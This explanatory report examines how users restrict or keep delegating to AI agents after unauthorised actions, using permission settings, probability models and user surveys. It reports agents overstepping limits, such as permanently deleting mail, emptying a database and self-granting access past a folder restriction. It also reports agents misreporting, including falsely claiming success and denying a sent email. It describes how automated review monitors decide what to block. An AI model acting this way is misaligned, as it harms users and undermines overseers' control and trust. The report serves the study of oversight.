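# How users change what they delegate after an AI agent oversteps

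## What counts as an overstep, and what can a user change afterwards?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act for a user, such as by running commands, editing files, sending messages or changing settings in other software. A chatbot can only draft an email for a person to send, but an agent with access to the mail account can also send it. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to work on the files of a software project. General assistants such as ChatGPT can now also act in a user's email and other accounts.

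An agent oversteps when it does more than its user authorised, even if it does it competently. For example, it might delete files that nobody mentioned or change a system unrelated to the request. Afterwards, some users restrict the agent and others carry on as before. Research on how they choose is recent, but psychologists and engineers have studied the same problem with autopilots and industrial controllers for decades.

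### Why a task comes with discretion

Delegation means handing an agent both a task and some discretion over how to do it. That discretion is hard to withhold because people delegate in short, loose instructions such as "fix a piece of code" (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026, *Babysitting AI Agents*). The agent has to interpret the request, plan the work, pick the actions and choose what to report back, and it can depart from what the user had in mind at any of these stages. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person must approve, check or take over.

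In an invented case, a user connects an assistant to her mailbox and tells it to tidy up, without saying whether it may delete anything. She expects folders, labels and some archived newsletters. The assistant sorts several thousand messages sensibly, then permanently deletes 600 that it has classed as clutter, including a year of letters from her landlord that she wanted to keep.

Ordinary mail software allows permanent deletion. In the Gmail developer reference, Google's *Method* page for the delete command warns that deletion is immediate and cannot be undone, and recommends the trash command instead. Permanent deletion also requires a permission covering the full mailbox, so in Gmail the assistant could have destroyed the letters only if it already had that permission.

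An agent can overstep even when it has permission for everything it does, because its permissions may allow more than the user asked for. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace but asked for a change to a single project. The agent changed other projects too, without any access control failing.

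### Errors, unfinished work and surprises

If the mailbox assistant files an invoice under newsletters, it has made a mistake within the job its user gave it. If it stops halfway through, it has failed to finish. Neither is an overstep. A more accurate assistant would file the invoice correctly, but oversteps need a different remedy because even a perfectly accurate assistant could delete mail without permission.

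Mittal and colleagues drew a similar line when they sorted failures that users had described on Reddit. They excluded outages and inability to do a task, and kept complaints about how the agent had behaved. Two of their 23 categories come close to what this report means by an overstep: acting outside the intended scope of the task, and taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Both belong to a group on autonomy boundaries, which made up 15.7% of the reported failures. That group only loosely matches oversteps, because it also includes agents that ask too often, and agents that ignored an explicit instruction are in a different group.

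Surprising actions are harder to separate from oversteps. Suppose the user approved a rule to delete every newsletter older than a year and was then startled by how many messages disappeared. She might be upset, but she had authorised the deletion.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor, and the agent sent the message without showing it to the user first. All 20 participants named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at an average of 4.65 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for this reaction, in which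 the user understands what the agent did and accepts that the work was competent, but still regrets that it acted without permission.

But the task was to *send* an email. One participant acknowledged having asked for exactly that, yet still wanted the agent to stop before the final step, so on a strict reading the agent did as it was told. A planning task in the same study gave a clearer, though almost harmless, example of an overstep. The agent saved a schedule file that nobody had requested, and 8 of the 20 participants remarked on it with surprise. People evidently don't take permission to do a task to include permission for its last, irreversible step. A study that counts regrets will therefore include some actions that users had explicitly authorised.

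### Permission modes and what the user sees

Products let users adjust the autonomy level through settings. The simplest is the permission prompt, where the user allows or denies a single action before it runs. Anthropic describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In ChatGPT, the prompt is a card describing the app and the proposed action. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users can decline the action or allow it once, and on some accounts they can also allow later actions without being asked.

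Auto-approve lets an agent act without asking, either for one kind of action or for nearly all of them. Claude Code's "accept edits" setting allows file edits and the common commands for deleting files in the project folder without a prompt, and the user reviews the changes afterwards. A user might not guess from the name that the setting covers deletion. A bypass mode switches off almost every prompt and safety check.

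Under automated review, a second model checks the agent's actions and allows them, blocks them or passes them to the user. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, skips the check for reading and for ordinary edits in the project folder. By default it blocks, among other things, the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began. The user sees no routine prompts. When an action is blocked, she gets a notification and the action is added to a list, where she can still approve it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary prompts return. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default for individual and team subscribers from August, and in October the company said that most of its other apps would follow. Codex has its own automated review, limited to requests that would otherwise have gone to the user,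 and its app labels each one with a status such as approved, denied or timed out.

Users can set standing rules in advance to always allow, always block or always ask about a kind of action. In Claude Code, a blocking rule applies in every mode, including bypass. A limit typed into the conversation, such as "don't push", is weaker. The reviewing model treats it as a reason to block, but it rereads the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost when the software condenses a long session. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a rule instead.

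The last arrangement, an isolated environment or sandbox, limits what the agent can reach. By default, Codex can write only inside the current project folder and has no network access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the agent can work within these limits without asking for approval, but must ask before going beyond them. The recommended setting depends on whether mistakes can be undone. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends this mode for folders under version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, and read-only access for folders without it.

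Users often combine these settings. For the mailbox, the practical difference between them is what the user learns before the letters are gone.

| Setting | What the user sees before the deletion |
|---|---|
| Permission prompt | A request she can refuse, though one request covering 600 messages may not show her the landlord's letters |
| Auto-approve | Nothing; she learns of it from the assistant's report, a log or a missing letter |
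| Automated review | Nothing if the reviewing model allows the deletion; a notice if it blocks it; a prompt if it passes the decision to her |
| Standing rule against permanent deletion | At most a notice that the rule stopped the attempt |
| Isolated environment | Nothing while the assistant works on a copy of the mailbox; a request when it needs to change the real one |

### What the user can change next

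A change in what a user delegates, permits or checks, made in response to evidence about the agent, is a recalibration. The owner of the mailbox has several to choose from, and can combine them:

- She can change the tasks, keeping the assistant for sorting and doing all deletion herself.
- She can cut back its tools and permissions. In ChatGPT this takes some care, because a stricter permission setting leaves the app's existing access to the mail account in place, and to end that access she has to disconnect the account.
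- She can rewrite the instructions: archive, never delete.
- She can check more, by reading a plan beforehand, watching the work or going through a log at the end.
- She can keep backups. One of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed relied on backups and on Git, a version-control system, to make an agent's mistakes recoverable.
- She can move to another product, or give up on agents for email.
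- She can do nothing.

Permissions and instructions make another unwanted deletion less likely, while a backup only reduces the loss if one happens. A user who adds a backup but changes no other setting has still responded to the overstep, though a study that measured only permission settings would record no change.

If a user changes nothing, the reason is also unclear. She may have decided that the convenience is worth an occasional loss, or meant to change a setting and forgotten. She may also not have noticed that anything was missing. This last possibility deserves some weight because the 73 experienced users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues tended to rate the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to spot.

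How much a user can tighten permissions after an overstep also depends on the permissions they started with. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode, which leaves a lot of room to tighten. A user who already approves each action has very little room, and may have to check more carefully or delegate less.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the user's attitude to the agent, and reliance is what she lets it do unchecked. The distinction comes from older research on automation. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention only as far as circumstances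 allow. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

The user who lost the letters may also think much worse of her assistant and still let it sort her mail every morning, because the alternative is an hour of sorting by hand. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the factors other than trust that influence reliance. Or she may still trust the assistant, but her employer turns it off. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people still permit, though that record does not explain their reasons.

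Users can rely on AI too much or too little. For AI advice, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The definition must be broader for agents, because an agent can do something competently without being authorised to do it. Ibrahim and colleagues also count inappropriate delegation as over-reliance. By that definition, the mailbox owner over-relies if she still lets the assistant delete emails permanently and never checks what it removed. She under-relies if she also takes back the sorting, which it had done properly, and spends her mornings doing it herself. Since both are errors, a finding that users tightened their settings doesn't by itself show that they chose well.

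Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes one function of a system from another. A user whose trust is highly specific could stop letting the agent delete emails but still let it label them. The students in the OpenClaw experiment made roughly this kind of distinction. Using the same agent in a single session, they reported average trust of 3.10 for the email task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four. The study cannot establish which feature of the email task lowered trust, because it had only 20 participants and the task differed from the others in several ways.

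### Suffering an overstep, watching one and reading about one

The owner of the mailbox, a colleague who saw it happen on her screen, and a stranger who read about it online might all change what they delegate, but they have different evidence. The owner lost her own emails, while the colleague learned something about the assistant without losing anything himself. The stranger may not know what the owner had asked for or which settings she used. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study had grown more cautious about agents after reading "horror stories".

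Mittal and colleagues compare two of these positions. Their participants read short scenarios of agent failures, rated them, and reported whether the same kind of failure had ever happened to them. Those who had experienced that kind of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious on a five-point scale than those who found it plausible but had never experienced it, and they were also more willing to delegate again. The researchers connect this with a known pattern in risky choice, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience.

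Another possible explanation is that the study recruited people who use agents often, so anyone who had quit after a bad failure was unlikely to take part. The ratings also cover all 23 kinds of failure, from flattery to leaked data, and only some of these are oversteps.

Participants in laboratory studies tend to be closer to watching an overstep than to suffering its consequences. The students who objected to the unreviewed email were using a test account with made-up documents, so none of them had a real message to regret.

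## How much should one overstep change what a user delegates?

Whether a user should cut back an agent's permissions after one overstep depends on how often the agent oversteps, how much damage it can do and how much effort it takes to check its work. Putting numbers on these gives a benchmark for judging what users actually do.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They use "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a person's trust has poor resolution, it hardly changes when a system gets much better or worse. By this standard, an overstep should lower a user's trust in proportion to what it reveals about the agent. The definitions don't specify the amount, but a simple probability model can give a first estimate.

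### Estimating the chance of another overstep

Suppose the owner of the mailbox had given her assistant 200 tasks without trouble before it deleted the landlord's letters. Let p be the chance that it oversteps on any one task. She doesn't know p, but a Beta distribution can describe how plausible she finds each possible value. Its two parameters, a and b, act as counts of oversteps and clean tasks. Her average estimate of p is a/(a + b), and after each task she adds one to the matching count.

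She has some idea of the risk before she first uses the assistant, so her tally doesn't start at zero. A prior, or starting distribution, of Beta(1, 99) puts the chance of an overstep at 1%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that this makes her as sure of the 1% as if she had already seen one overstep in 100 tasks. Her starting belief might come from similar products or from other people. Lee and See count gossip among the sources of initial trust, and in *TIP* (2023), a mathematical model of trust in teams of people and robots, each person also learns from how much a teammate trusts a robot.

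The 200 clean tasks turn Beta(1, 99) into Beta(1, 299), with a mean of 1/300, or about 0.33%. The deletion adds one to the first count, which raises the mean to 2/301, or about 0.66%. One overstep has nearly doubled her estimate, yet she should still expect the assistant to stay within its limits in more than 99 tasks out of 100. Another 299 clean tasks would bring the estimate back to 1/300.

A new user with the same prior has seen only 10 clean tasks. An overstep raises his estimate from 1/110, or 0.91%, to 2/111, or 1.80%. His estimate roughly doubles, as the experienced owner's does, but it rises by 0.89 percentage points rather than 0.33. It should move further because he has seen fewer clean tasks.

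The doubling comes from the 1 in Beta(1, 99). A user who starts with Beta(0.5, 49.5) also expects an overstep in 1% of tasks, but holds that view less firmly. After 200 clean tasks, one overstep triples her estimate, from 0.2% to 0.6%. With Beta(5, 495), a firmer version of the same view, the estimate rises only from 0.71% to 0.86%. Winkler and colleagues similarly found in medical data that even priors statisticians regard as neutral led to very different answers about an event that had never happened. Two reasonable users can therefore react differently to the same overstep, and a researcher who doesn't know what they expected beforehand will struggle to say which of them overreacted.

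### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worthwhile when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. Let d be the chance that a check catches an overstep in time, L the loss from an overstep that gets through, and c the cost of checking one task. The user should check when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose the owner values her lost letters at $300. Reading the assistant's plan would catch half of all oversteps and take a minute and a half of her time, which she values at $0.75. Before the deletion, a check was worth 1/300 × 0.5 × $300 = $0.50 per task, less than it cost, so she was right not to check. Afterwards, it is worth 2/301 × 0.5 × $300, or about $1.00, so she should start checking.

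By the same rule, she should stop checking once p falls to c/(d × L), here 0.5%, which would take about 100 more clean tasks. The new user's estimate was 0.91% before anything went wrong, so he should already have been checking.

| Loss from one overstep | Value of a check before the overstep | Value afterwards | Response if a check costs $0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $0.005 | $0.01 | Don't check |
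| $300 | $0.50 | $1.00 | Start checking after the overstep |
| $30,000 | $50 | $100 | Check from the start |

If checking cost $3, it would save money only if the assistant overstepped in more than half of its tasks. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a closely related condition for when a person should review data software has extracted from a document. No single confidence level suits every field, because the cost of an error and the reviewer's skill vary. A review that costs as much as the error it might prevent never saves money, however unreliable the software is.

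The d of 0.5 is an assumption, and measured catch rates should replace it where they exist. If d is low, checking is a poor remedy. Suppose the loss is $30,000 and the assistant's plan is so vague that a check catches only one overstep in twenty. After the deletion, the expected loss is about $199 per task. A check passes the test because it prevents about $10 of that loss, but it leaves $189. Removing the permission to delete prevents the whole loss. The owner should do that unless having the assistant delete mail is worth about $190 per task to her, which is hard to imagine.

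The rule also leaves out checks that wrongly stop the agent. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) give an expected-value method for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It includes false alarms, misses, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. If the mailbox owner wrongly stops 2% of proper tasks, and each mistake costs her $20 in repeated work, false alarms add about $0.40 to the cost of a check. The total is then $1.15, and checking doesn't pay even after the deletion.

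People may find it hard to estimate p and L separately after a painful loss. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a study of code review by language models, applies a standard result from decision theory: a change in the loss from an error should move the threshold for acting, but not the estimated probability of the error. An overstep that costs $30,000 adds one to the tally, just like one that costs $3. But if the owner had assumed, for instance, that deleted mail would go to the trash, she should raise her estimate of L, and that alone might justify checking.

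### What a clean record proves

A user who has never seen an agent overstep can apply the rule of three. If the agent has completed n independent tasks without overstepping, she can be 95% confident that its chance of overstepping on each task is at most about 3/n. For this rule, Winkler and colleagues cite a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, whose examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatal accident.

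The 3/n rule estimates how high p, the chance of an overstep on each task, could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* shows for medical trials. For 200 clean tasks, the rule and the exact formula both give about 1.5%. For 20 tasks, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula 13.9%. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) reports that the two agree to the nearest percentage point above 30 cases.

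The owner should use her average estimate of 0.33% in the checking rule, because the decision is about expected losses. The 1.5% limit is more than four times as high, and she shouldn't use it just to be cautious. Winkler and colleagues show the danger with the case of a newborn, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. When they used the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate, the baby's chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using the average estimate, so the "cautious" figure made the disease look less likely.

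The rule of three is more useful for showing how little a short record proves. If an overstep could cost $30,000, a $0.75 check with an even chance of catching it saves money on average whenever the chance of an overstep is above 1 in 20,000 per task. By the rule of three, a user would need 60,000 clean tasks to be 95% confident that the chance was lower than that. Hardly anyone will have such a record with one version of an agent.

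### When past tasks are a poor guide

The tally treats every task as an independent trial with the same p. This assumption is often wrong, which tends to make the simple estimate too low.

An overstep may have a cause that persists. Suppose the owner had never asked the assistant to tidy up before. She thought there was a 5% chance that it took such requests as permission to delete, in which case it would delete something in half of these tasks. Otherwise, the chance of an overstep was 1/300 per task. She therefore estimated a 2.8% chance of an overstep on the first task. After the assistant deletes the letters, the chance that it has this fault rises to 89% by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The chance of another deletion the next time she asks is 44%. A check would now be worth about $67, and removing the permission or changing the instruction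 might be better still.

Lee and See's account of trust in automation helps to explain this jump. They distinguish three things people base their trust on, which are performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A deletion is only one failure of performance, but it may reveal a lot about the assistant's process. A user who reacts more strongly than one failure seems to justify may have concluded, perhaps correctly, that it does.

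Errors can also come in clusters. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found that knowing about an agent's earlier errors improved forecasts of later ones in two collections of recorded runs, one of them from coding agents. A false claim can stay in the material the agent is working from and cause further mistakes. The analysis was exploratory, with provisional labels, and many of the errors were false statements or failed commands rather than oversteps. Still, it gives users a reason to watch the rest of a session closely after an error.

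*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how the share of an agent's actions worth reviewing changes when errors spread. If errors are independent, the lowest-cost policy is to review every action when the expected harm from each exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. If unreviewed errors lead to more errors, reviewing some of the actions can be worthwhile even when the expected harm from each is below the cost of review. In one example with a low-stakes agent, the best share to review is about a fifth. The formula is conceptual and isn't based on estimates from real agents.

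Shared causes can also make a second opinion less useful. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap. The second agent was continuing the work, not reviewing it, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often a checker would miss an error. Still, a user who has one copy of a model check another should be wary of assuming a high d.

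A model update can make the whole record stale, because the 200 clean tasks were done by an agent that the owner no longer uses. She might decide to count each of them as a tenth of a task. Her estimate would then be 1/120, or 0.83%, and a check would be worth $1.25 before anything has gone wrong. She can't rely on noticing a decline herself. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid whose reliability sometimes fell without warning. If the aid had started at 90% reliable, it had to get about 4.6 percentage points worse before people had an even chance of reporting the change within 100 trials. If it had started at 75%, a fall of 2.5 points was enough. These participants knew to look for a decline.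 The owner may need to notice a much smaller change, since a doubling of p from 0.33% to 0.66% is only a third of a point.

An average over all tasks can hide a risky kind of task. If 40 of the owner's 200 clean tasks involved deleting mail and the other 160 only sorting it, she could estimate the overstep rate for each kind separately, starting both from Beta(1, 99). The overstep raises the estimate for deletion from 0.71% to 1.42%, while the estimate for sorting stays at 0.38%. On these figures, she should have been checking deletions already, and she can keep delegating sorting without checks.

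A task's surroundings also matter. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 16 models the same tasks with and without various hazards. One hazard was a message from someone other than the user asking to change what the user wanted. With that message present, the agents failed 42.2% of the tasks they had passed without it. An assistant that has behaved well in a quiet mailbox may not do so in one full of other people's requests.

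A record may also be clean only because nobody looked hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study searched for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the owner notices only a quarter of oversteps, 200 apparently clean tasks give her about as much evidence as 50 that she had checked thoroughly. Her estimate should then have been 1/150, or 0.67%, which would have justified checking before the letters disappeared.

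Users may not be able to rely on the agent's own reports. Lia and Dipta found that agents claimed too much, for instance by reporting success on an unfinished task, in 27.4% of runs without hazards and 61.4% of runs with all hazards present. An occasional thorough check is therefore worth more than the loss it prevents, because it also helps the user judge how far to trust the rest of the record.

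### How well the model fits people

People's trust follows a tally of this kind fairly closely, at least in one laboratory task. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used a Beta distribution to predict how much people would trust a machine after each success or failure. They let the weights of successes and failures differ from person to person. Their data came from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones on a surveillance mission and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable.

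The model's typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. It learned from each person's first ten ratings and then from every tenth rating. When it received only every 25th rating, the error rose to 0.085.

A good fit doesn't mean people updated as they should. Most participants gave a failure more weight than a success, whereas the mailbox tally counts each task once. In one illustration, Guo and Yang give a failure a weight of 50 and a success a weight of 20. With those weights, a person's trust in a 90% reliable machine would eventually settle at 0.78. If trust is meant to match reliability, that is too low, and more experience wouldn't correct it. Extra weight on failures makes more sense when a failure may point to a lasting fault.

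Some participants didn't fit the model. Guo and Yang sorted people into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the drones' performance and then settled; "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. An average reaction to an overstep could also combine people who overreact with people who had little trust to lose.

The setting was also simpler than a mailbox. Guo and Yang assumed that the machine's ability was constant, that each trial either succeeded or failed, and that people learned the result at once, whereas a mailbox's owner might discover a missing letter months later. Their model predicts ratings of trust, not reliance.

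## What do users say they do after an agent oversteps?

Guo and Yang's participants worked with simulated drones, while three studies from 2026 asked people about AI agents. Most of the answers describe continuing to use the agent, but with changes such as clearer instructions, closer checking or a confirmation before certain actions. These are people's own accounts, and none of the researchers followed users after an overstep to record what they delegated next.

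### Oversteps among users' complaints

Mittal and colleagues looked for unsolicited complaints in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI agents and language models, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They listed 23 kinds of failure based on samples of these posts, then used a language model to search the whole collection for them. The model flagged 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers checked its work against 95 posts that two of them had labelled by hand. On average across the categories, 95% of the failures it flagged were real, but it missed about a third of those the researchers had found.

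The group on autonomy boundaries contains 1,037 of the failures, or 15.7%:

| What the agent did | Failures | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Worked outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asked for permission needlessly | 81 | 1.2% |
| Acted outside its assigned role | 52 | 0.8% |
| Started unnecessary sub-agents or gave them too much power | 42 | 0.6% |

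Without the complaints about needless requests for permission, the share falls to 14.4%. But other groups also contain oversteps. Ignoring an explicit instruction accounts for 13.0% of all failures, and departing from the expected procedure accounts for another 11.5%. The researchers illustrate the second kind with a scenario based on real posts, in which an agent empties a live database after promising its user not to do anything destructive without asking. If every failure of these two kinds were an overstep, the total would reach 39%.

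These figures are shares of complaints, and people tend to post about what surprised or annoyed them. When the researchers later surveyed users, the failures they had experienced most often bore no relation to the ones most common on Reddit.

### Willingness to delegate again

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people in July and August 2026. Participants typically used agents at least once a day, and nearly half were software engineers. Before seeing any examples, they were asked to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific incident that fitted the researchers' definition of a failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated that failure said they had experienced it, and users are unlikely to change a setting because of an incident they don't remember.

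Each participant then read about five kinds of failure, each with a short scenario, and said whether that failure had ever happened to them. They rated how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks afterwards. Of the 365 sets of ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure, 114 from people who hadn't but could imagine it, and 64 from people who thought it wouldn't happen in their work.

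On a five-point scale, people who had experienced a failure rated their willingness to delegate again 0.87 points higher than those who could imagine it and 0.98 points higher than those who thought it implausible. They also rated the failure as less serious, by 0.60 and 0.84 points respectively.

Nobody rated their willingness to delegate before the failure happened, so this doesn't show that failures make people keener to delegate. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who saw an AI tool make more errors used it less, with no significant difference between errors on easy and hard tasks. The experiment involved faulty work, not unauthorised actions, but it gives a reason to expect that a failure lowers reliance at first, even among people who later describe it calmly.

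Participants were least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed security controls. In one scenario, a coding agent that was supposed to stay within one folder gave itself permission to edit a settings file elsewhere and overwrote it. Participants rated the seriousness of this kind of failure 4.24 on average. Their willingness to delegate again averaged 2.14, 0.90 points lower than for the other failures.

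Only 5 of the 17 people who rated this failure had experienced it, compared with about half of the raters for other failures. People who only imagine a failure are less willing to delegate anyway, which would pull the average down. But if having experienced a failure raises willingness by about 0.9 points, the different mix of raters explains only about 0.2 of the 0.90-point gap, so most of the effect seems to come from the failure itself. A plausible reason is that the obvious remedy is to add another restriction, and a user whose agent has already got around one has less reason to rely on the next.

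### Why a failure that happened might deter less than an imagined one

Some of the difference may come from the survey's design. Participants who had experienced a failure rated their own most recent case, while the others rated the kind of failure they had just read about. For the same kind of failure, one person might be recalling a skipped test and another picturing an emptied database. If mild failures are more common than disasters, the most recent case would usually be mild.

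The direction of cause is also uncertain. People who delegate freely give agents more chances to fail, so users who have experienced more failures may have been more willing to delegate all along. Mittal and colleagues accounted for differences between participants in their statistical model, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

#### Learning that the harm is manageable

Mittal and colleagues suggest that experienced users worry less because they know remedies that have worked before. After an agent exceeded its limits, one participant discarded all its changes and redid the fix by hand. This person rated the incident only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

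Research on how people predict their feelings makes this explanation plausible. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* gives two main reasons why people overestimate the emotional impact of future events. They focus on the event and forget what else will be happening, and they underestimate their ability to adapt. Someone imagining the loss of a year of letters may not think about the copies the landlord still has.

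For everyday events, however, the error is small. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, analysed two weeks of diaries from 69 people. Each morning, they named the event they were least looking forward to and predicted how it would make them feel. In the evening, they rated how they had felt. They had overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The smaller of the agent survey's two gaps in seriousness is nearly four times that size. The comparison is rough, because bad feelings and seriousness differ and an overstep usually comes as a surprise. Still, ordinary prediction errors probably explain only part of the gap.

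If manageability is the main explanation, the gap should be largest for failures users can reverse, such as an unwanted edit in a folder with version control. It should nearly disappear for a sent email or a permanent deletion. The survey's overall averages don't test this.

#### Described and experienced risk

The pattern in risky choice that Mittal and colleagues invoke is called the description–experience gap. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews the experiments behind it. In one, people choose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. When told the odds, most accept the certain loss. When they have to discover the odds by pressing buttons and watching the results, most take the gamble, as if the rare loss mattered less than its probability warrants. Across experiments that offered one risky and one safe option,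 choices differed by an average of 18.7 percentage points between the two ways of learning the odds.

One reason is that a small sample often misses a rare event. Someone who tries the gamble ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing the loss. If the mailbox assistant oversteps once in 300 tasks on average, its owner has about an even chance of seeing no overstep in 200 tasks.

But this mechanism doesn't fit the survey well. It would make people who had never experienced the rare event relaxed, yet in the survey they were the wary ones. Respondents also had to suppose that the failure had happened to them, so its probability should have mattered little.

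Many of the failures weren't rare, either. Of the 17 people who rated how often agents give in to a user's view against the evidence, 15 had seen it happen. Ludvig and Spetch showed in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (2011) that the gap between choices from description and choices from experience can appear without rare events, using gambles with two equally likely outcomes. People usually take more risks over losses than over gains when gambles are described to them, but those who learned from experience took more risks over gains. This gives no reason to expect experience to make people more tolerant of common losses.

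The idea may still apply in a looser sense. A user who has seen one overstep in several hundred tasks also remembers the tasks that went without incident, while someone reading a scenario sees only the overstep.

#### Users who had already given up

Experience can also make people more cautious than the risk warrants. Psychologists call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on a cold one again. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* explains that the caution can last because a person who abandons an option after one very bad result gets no more evidence about it, and so never learns whether that result was typical.

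A tester in Accounting Today's *Rogue agents* decided to retire an agent after two incidents. It deleted, without asking, an invoice that it took for a duplicate. It also used its access to his inbox to email a vendor and reschedule a delivery, then denied sending the message when he asked about it. A survey of frequent users would miss anyone who reacts like this and stops using agents altogether.

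This kind of survivorship could produce the whole gap without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that after a failure, 30% of users give up and would rate their willingness to delegate at 1, while the other 70% carry on and rate it at 4. The average for all users is 3.1. If people predict their own reactions correctly, those who only imagine the failure will also average 3.1. But a survey that reaches only the users who carried on will find an average of 4.0 among those who experienced the failure, which is 0.9 higher.

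A dropout rate of 30% seems high for failures such as flattery or stopping too early. Many users would also stop delegating one kind of task but keep using agents, and the survey could still reach them. Survivorship bias is therefore more likely to explain part of the gap than all of it.

The time since the incident could also matter. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who drove less riskily for at least two months after a severe collision. In the third month their risky driving increased again, though it stayed below its level before the collision. Mittal and colleagues asked participants about their most recent incident, however long ago it had happened, so some may have answered after a cautious period had ended.

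The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It shows that many frequent users have found ways to cope with the failures they remember, but it is a poor basis for predicting how someone will react to a first serious overstep.

### What users say they change

Mittal and colleagues asked participants what they did right after the failure and what they had changed, or would change, in the longer term. The researchers sorted the longer-term answers into changes to the agent's instructions, changes to its permissions, more checking by the user, and other remedies.

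Among people who had experienced the failure, new instructions were the most common remedy, at 36%. Participants turned to permissions after failures involving autonomy, and to checking the output by hand after an agent had misreported its work or gamed a test of success.

Some users combined several remedies. The participant who had discarded the agent's changes began stating the limits of each task explicitly and reading the changes before saving them to the project's history, instead of relying on the agent's summary. Another, whose agent had kept expanding a piece of work, told it not to write code until they had agreed on the scope, and set limits on time and the number of attempts.

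Users often choose to give the agent instructions, even though ignoring explicit instructions was the second most common failure on Reddit. An instruction takes seconds to write and leaves the agent's useful powers intact. It may also be the right remedy if the original request was vague, as the mailbox owner's was.

People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose permission changes, while those who had experienced one leaned more towards instructions and checking. Mittal and colleagues think that experience makes people more pragmatic. The mix of failures could also explain the difference. Few participants had experienced bypassed security controls or leaked information, for which restricting permissions is a natural response, but many had experienced flattery or misplaced confidence, which no permission setting can prevent. People would therefore have proposed more permission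 changes for the imagined cases even if the two groups were equally pragmatic.

The wording of the question also allowed people who had experienced a failure to list changes they "would make" alongside those they had made, so the 36% includes some plans that may never have been carried out.

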